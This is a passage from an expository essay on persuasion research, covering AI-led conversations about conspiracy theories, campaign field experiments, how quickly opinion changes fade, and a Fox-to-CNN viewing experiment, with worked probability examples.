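*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations with an AI system about events that had only just happened reduced belief in conspiracy theories. After the first assassination attempt on Trump, when little was known about the gunman, the AI system relied less on evidence and more on advice to use credible sources and admit uncertainty. People can also take this approach in their own arguments, for example by saying "Nobody knows yet, and I'd wait for the investigation."

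A person can't match an AI system's ability to produce many facts on any subject within a second. Preparation only partly makes up for this. The elite debaters had years of training and eight hours of research, and they did about one point better than the tournament's best amateurs, who had neither. Ordinary participants gained 4.7 points just by having the conversation. Someone with a free evening may therefore do better to spend it talking to her brother than preparing.

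She also has an existing relationship with her listener, whereas all the persuaders in the UK experiments were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI systems' advantage may not extend to people whom the listener already knows and trusts. Nobody has yet run the same comparison between an AI system and a listener's sister.

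## Whether the change lasts and reaches votes

Arguments that change people's survey answers usually win a candidate few votes in a general election, and much of the change in answers fades within weeks. Someone who argues to win votes therefore needs to judge success differently from someone who wants a friend to accept a fact.

### Forty-nine campaign experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, examined 49 field experiments, most of which randomly varied which voters got a real campaign's letters, phone calls, visits or advertisements. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Based on the 40 earlier experiments, they estimated that contact in the last two months before an election won over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

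The two researchers ran the other nine with Working America, an organisation whose canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it. This approach made no detectable difference on average in the last two months before the 2016 election. Yet the same organisation's canvassers had persuaded voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, which chose the party's candidate. A conversation there raised support for the canvassers' choice by about 11 percentage points, measured a week later.

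Campaigns also persuade people about ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law. The average effect was 3.2 points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.0. Kalla and Broockman report clear effects in primaries too, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the average of 4.5 points in earlier experiments has a plausible range of −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero.

### Why surveys find larger effects

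Timing explains part of the difference. Survey researchers usually measure opinions within minutes of the persuasion attempt, often when no election is near. Four campaign experiments measured effects at different stages, shown here in approximate percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
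| Letters in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements for Rick Perry, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are distinguishable from zero. The later estimates are imprecise, so late letters could have moved people several points without a detectable effect. But early persuasion shrank in all four campaigns, and in Perry's it disappeared within a week.

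Attention may explain why letters and advertisements do worse than survey experiments, because survey participants are paid to read something a voter might throw away. It can't explain the doorstep results, since the canvassers spoke to voters in person.

Kalla and Broockman put more weight on competing messages and party labels. By October, voters have heard most of the arguments they will remember, and the ballot shows which candidate belongs to their party. Ballot measures have no party label, and all the candidates in a primary share the same one, so an argument can have more effect. But elections were not randomly assigned to these types. Voters may know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, which would also make them easier to persuade.

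Survey experiments also tend to measure views on issues, whereas these campaigns were trying to change which candidate people chose. People can change their view on one issue and still choose the same candidate.

Some voters in general elections do change their vote. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate race, a group that supported abortion rights wrote to voters who had said in a survey that they agreed with it. Many of them didn't realise that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The letters corrected this mistake and shifted the vote by about 4 points. The group knew what these voters cared about and had a relevant fact they hadn't heard. A friend may know as much about what one person cares about, but would still need a relevant fact that is new to that person.

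Working America also used early experiments to find out which voters responded. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state, choosing voters this way won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls and intuition. Kalla and Broockman caution that successes so close to an election could be flukes.

Most of the 49 experiments measured the effect of a single contact from a campaign, usually a Democratic or liberal one. They leave open whether years of arguments with a friend change votes, and whether a candidate loses votes by adopting unpopular policies.

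A volunteer with one free weekend before a general election would probably do more by getting supporters to vote than by trying to change people's votes. Canvassing in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points in 2016, or about 20 extra votes per 1,000 supporters contacted. The combined estimate for late persuasion in person or by phone is about six switched votes per 1,000, and the true figure could be zero. Six switched votes change the margin by 12, because each one also takes a vote from the other side.

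### How quickly effects fade

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers showed Americans and Britons fact-checks of four false claims, including that antibiotics work against the disease and that China created the virus as a weapon. Belief in the claims fell immediately, and often fell furthest among people who had been most misinformed. By the next survey, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. At most about a quarter of the initial effect in the United States and a third in Britain could plausibly have survived. Reading the fact-checks a second time lowered belief again, but not reliably more than reading them for the first time.

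Changes in political opinion sometimes last longer. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Coppock and two colleagues in which the effect halved over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. In one of its own experiments, people who watched a clip from MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, in favour of breaking up large technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more companies on average than people who watched a cookery clip. A week later, the difference was 0.23. In another experiment, the effect of articles presented as coming from the right-leaning Fox News had almost vanished after a week. Many participants didn't return for the second survey, and politicians within each party disagree on the topic.

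The effects of different arguments don't all fade at the same rate. The effect of canvassing in Miami lasted at least three months, while the effect of text conversations with debaters was undetectable after five to ten months.

Suppose a conversation moves people by 8 points and the effect halves every ten days. The effect remaining after *t* days is

8 × (1/2)^(*t*/10).

If an 8-point effect halves every ten days, 4 points remain after ten days, 2 after 20 and 1 after 30. If it instead halves once and then stays constant, as in the study by Coppock and his colleagues, 4 points remain after 30 days. The two patterns are identical on the tenth day, so researchers need a later survey to distinguish them.

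If the change halves every ten days, a conversation every ten days would have to restore 4 points to bring it back to 8. A conversation every 30 days would have to restore 7. Repeating an argument often enough can therefore maintain a change even if the argument is less effective than it was the first time. If conversations every ten days each still added 8 points, the total would climb toward 16.

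It isn't clear which of these is realistic. Baum and colleagues gave people two doses of partisan news, but their results were too uncertain to show whether the effects accumulate. They calculated that a proper test would need roughly 12,000 to 36,000 people, even if the second dose worked as well as the first.

Listeners also keep hearing from their own side between conversations. Nyhan thinks the best approach is ultimately to weaken the link between false claims and group identity, and to reduce the messages from politicians and media that reinforce those claims.

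### A month of CNN

In an experiment reported in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used viewing data to find regular Fox News viewers, then paid some of them to watch CNN for a month. CNN was much more critical of President Trump. The journalism magazine CJR (2022) reports that 92% of the participants called themselves Republicans. They watched about 14 hours of Fox a week.

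*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that 763 people were willing to watch a different network for at least an hour a week. In September 2020 the researchers offered a randomly chosen 40% of them $15 an hour to do so. These viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 23 hours in all. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and their average score was 12.4 out of 15 (Picot, *Priority Theme Spotlight*).

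The viewers learned things that Fox had seldom covered. They became less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies, that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Joe Biden wanted to eliminate all police funding. Their support for voting by mail rose. They felt about 3 points less warm toward Trump and were less confident that Fox would report it if he did something bad.

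But their attitudes on policing, race and climate change were largely unchanged. They did not trust Biden more or think better of CNN. The researchers found no effect on how they voted for president.

Two months after the experiment, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox, and the changes in their opinions had faded. During the experiment they had received 23 hours of new information, which is more than most people could supply in an argument.

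The experiment can't separate the effect of watching more CNN from that of watching less Fox. It also doesn't show that CNN gives a complete picture. CNN gave much less coverage than Fox to agreements to normalize relations between Israel and two Arab states, which Trump's supporters regarded as an achievement. The researchers chose Fox viewers because a Republican was president, and said they would have asked CNN viewers to switch under a Democratic president, so the result isn't evidence that the right depends more on its own media than the left does.

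### Whether people tell researchers what they want to hear

The researchers were paying the CNN viewers, who might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But then one might have expected them to praise CNN.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five designs from earlier research with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers hoped to find. If participants were eager to please, this information should have made the effects larger, but it did not alter them. Even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently change the results.

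Some participants may have missed the information or the offer of money, since people often rush through online surveys. The result is still reassuring about ordinary survey experiments, in which researchers don't announce what they hope to find. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed the wider evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

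Some answers may still be insincere. Partisans who don't care about pleasing a researcher may want to show support for their own side, as some Trump voters seemed to do when asked about the inauguration photographs. People are also probably more reluctant to disappoint a neighbour than a survey company.

### Checking one's own arguments

If Ray says "Fair enough" when his neighbour shows him the burglary figures, he may have changed his mind, or he may want his dinner. Suppose an argument persuades one listener in five. Persuaded listeners say "Fair enough" 90% of the time, and the others say it 40% of the time to be polite. The chance that the argument persuaded someone who says it is

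(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%.

Now suppose that 60% of persuaded listeners, but only 5% of the others, mention the new figures themselves three weeks later. If all the neighbour knows is that Ray did this, the chance that the argument persuaded him is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%.

Silence is weaker evidence of persuasion than either of these. An opponent who stops replying may be thinking, bored or angry. Her silence is evidence that she changed her mind only if persuaded people stop replying more often than others do.

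A more careful arguer can ask for a rating out of ten before the conversation and repeat the question in the same words a few weeks later. If Ray answered eight next month, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting change than the eight he gave during the conversation about his mother, especially if he had just been talking about something else.

Even then, something else may have changed Ray's answer, and there is no control group to rule that out. What he says to his own side is better evidence than what he says to his neighbour, because he risks an argument if he tells a friend who votes the same way that burglary has fallen.

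The neighbour hasn't necessarily failed if Ray sounds the same as before. If Ray has gone from 95% to 80% sure that burglary is rising, he will probably still say it is. If he accepts the figures in March but repeats the old claim in May, showing him the figures again may work about as well as it did the first time, as happened with the pandemic fact-checks.
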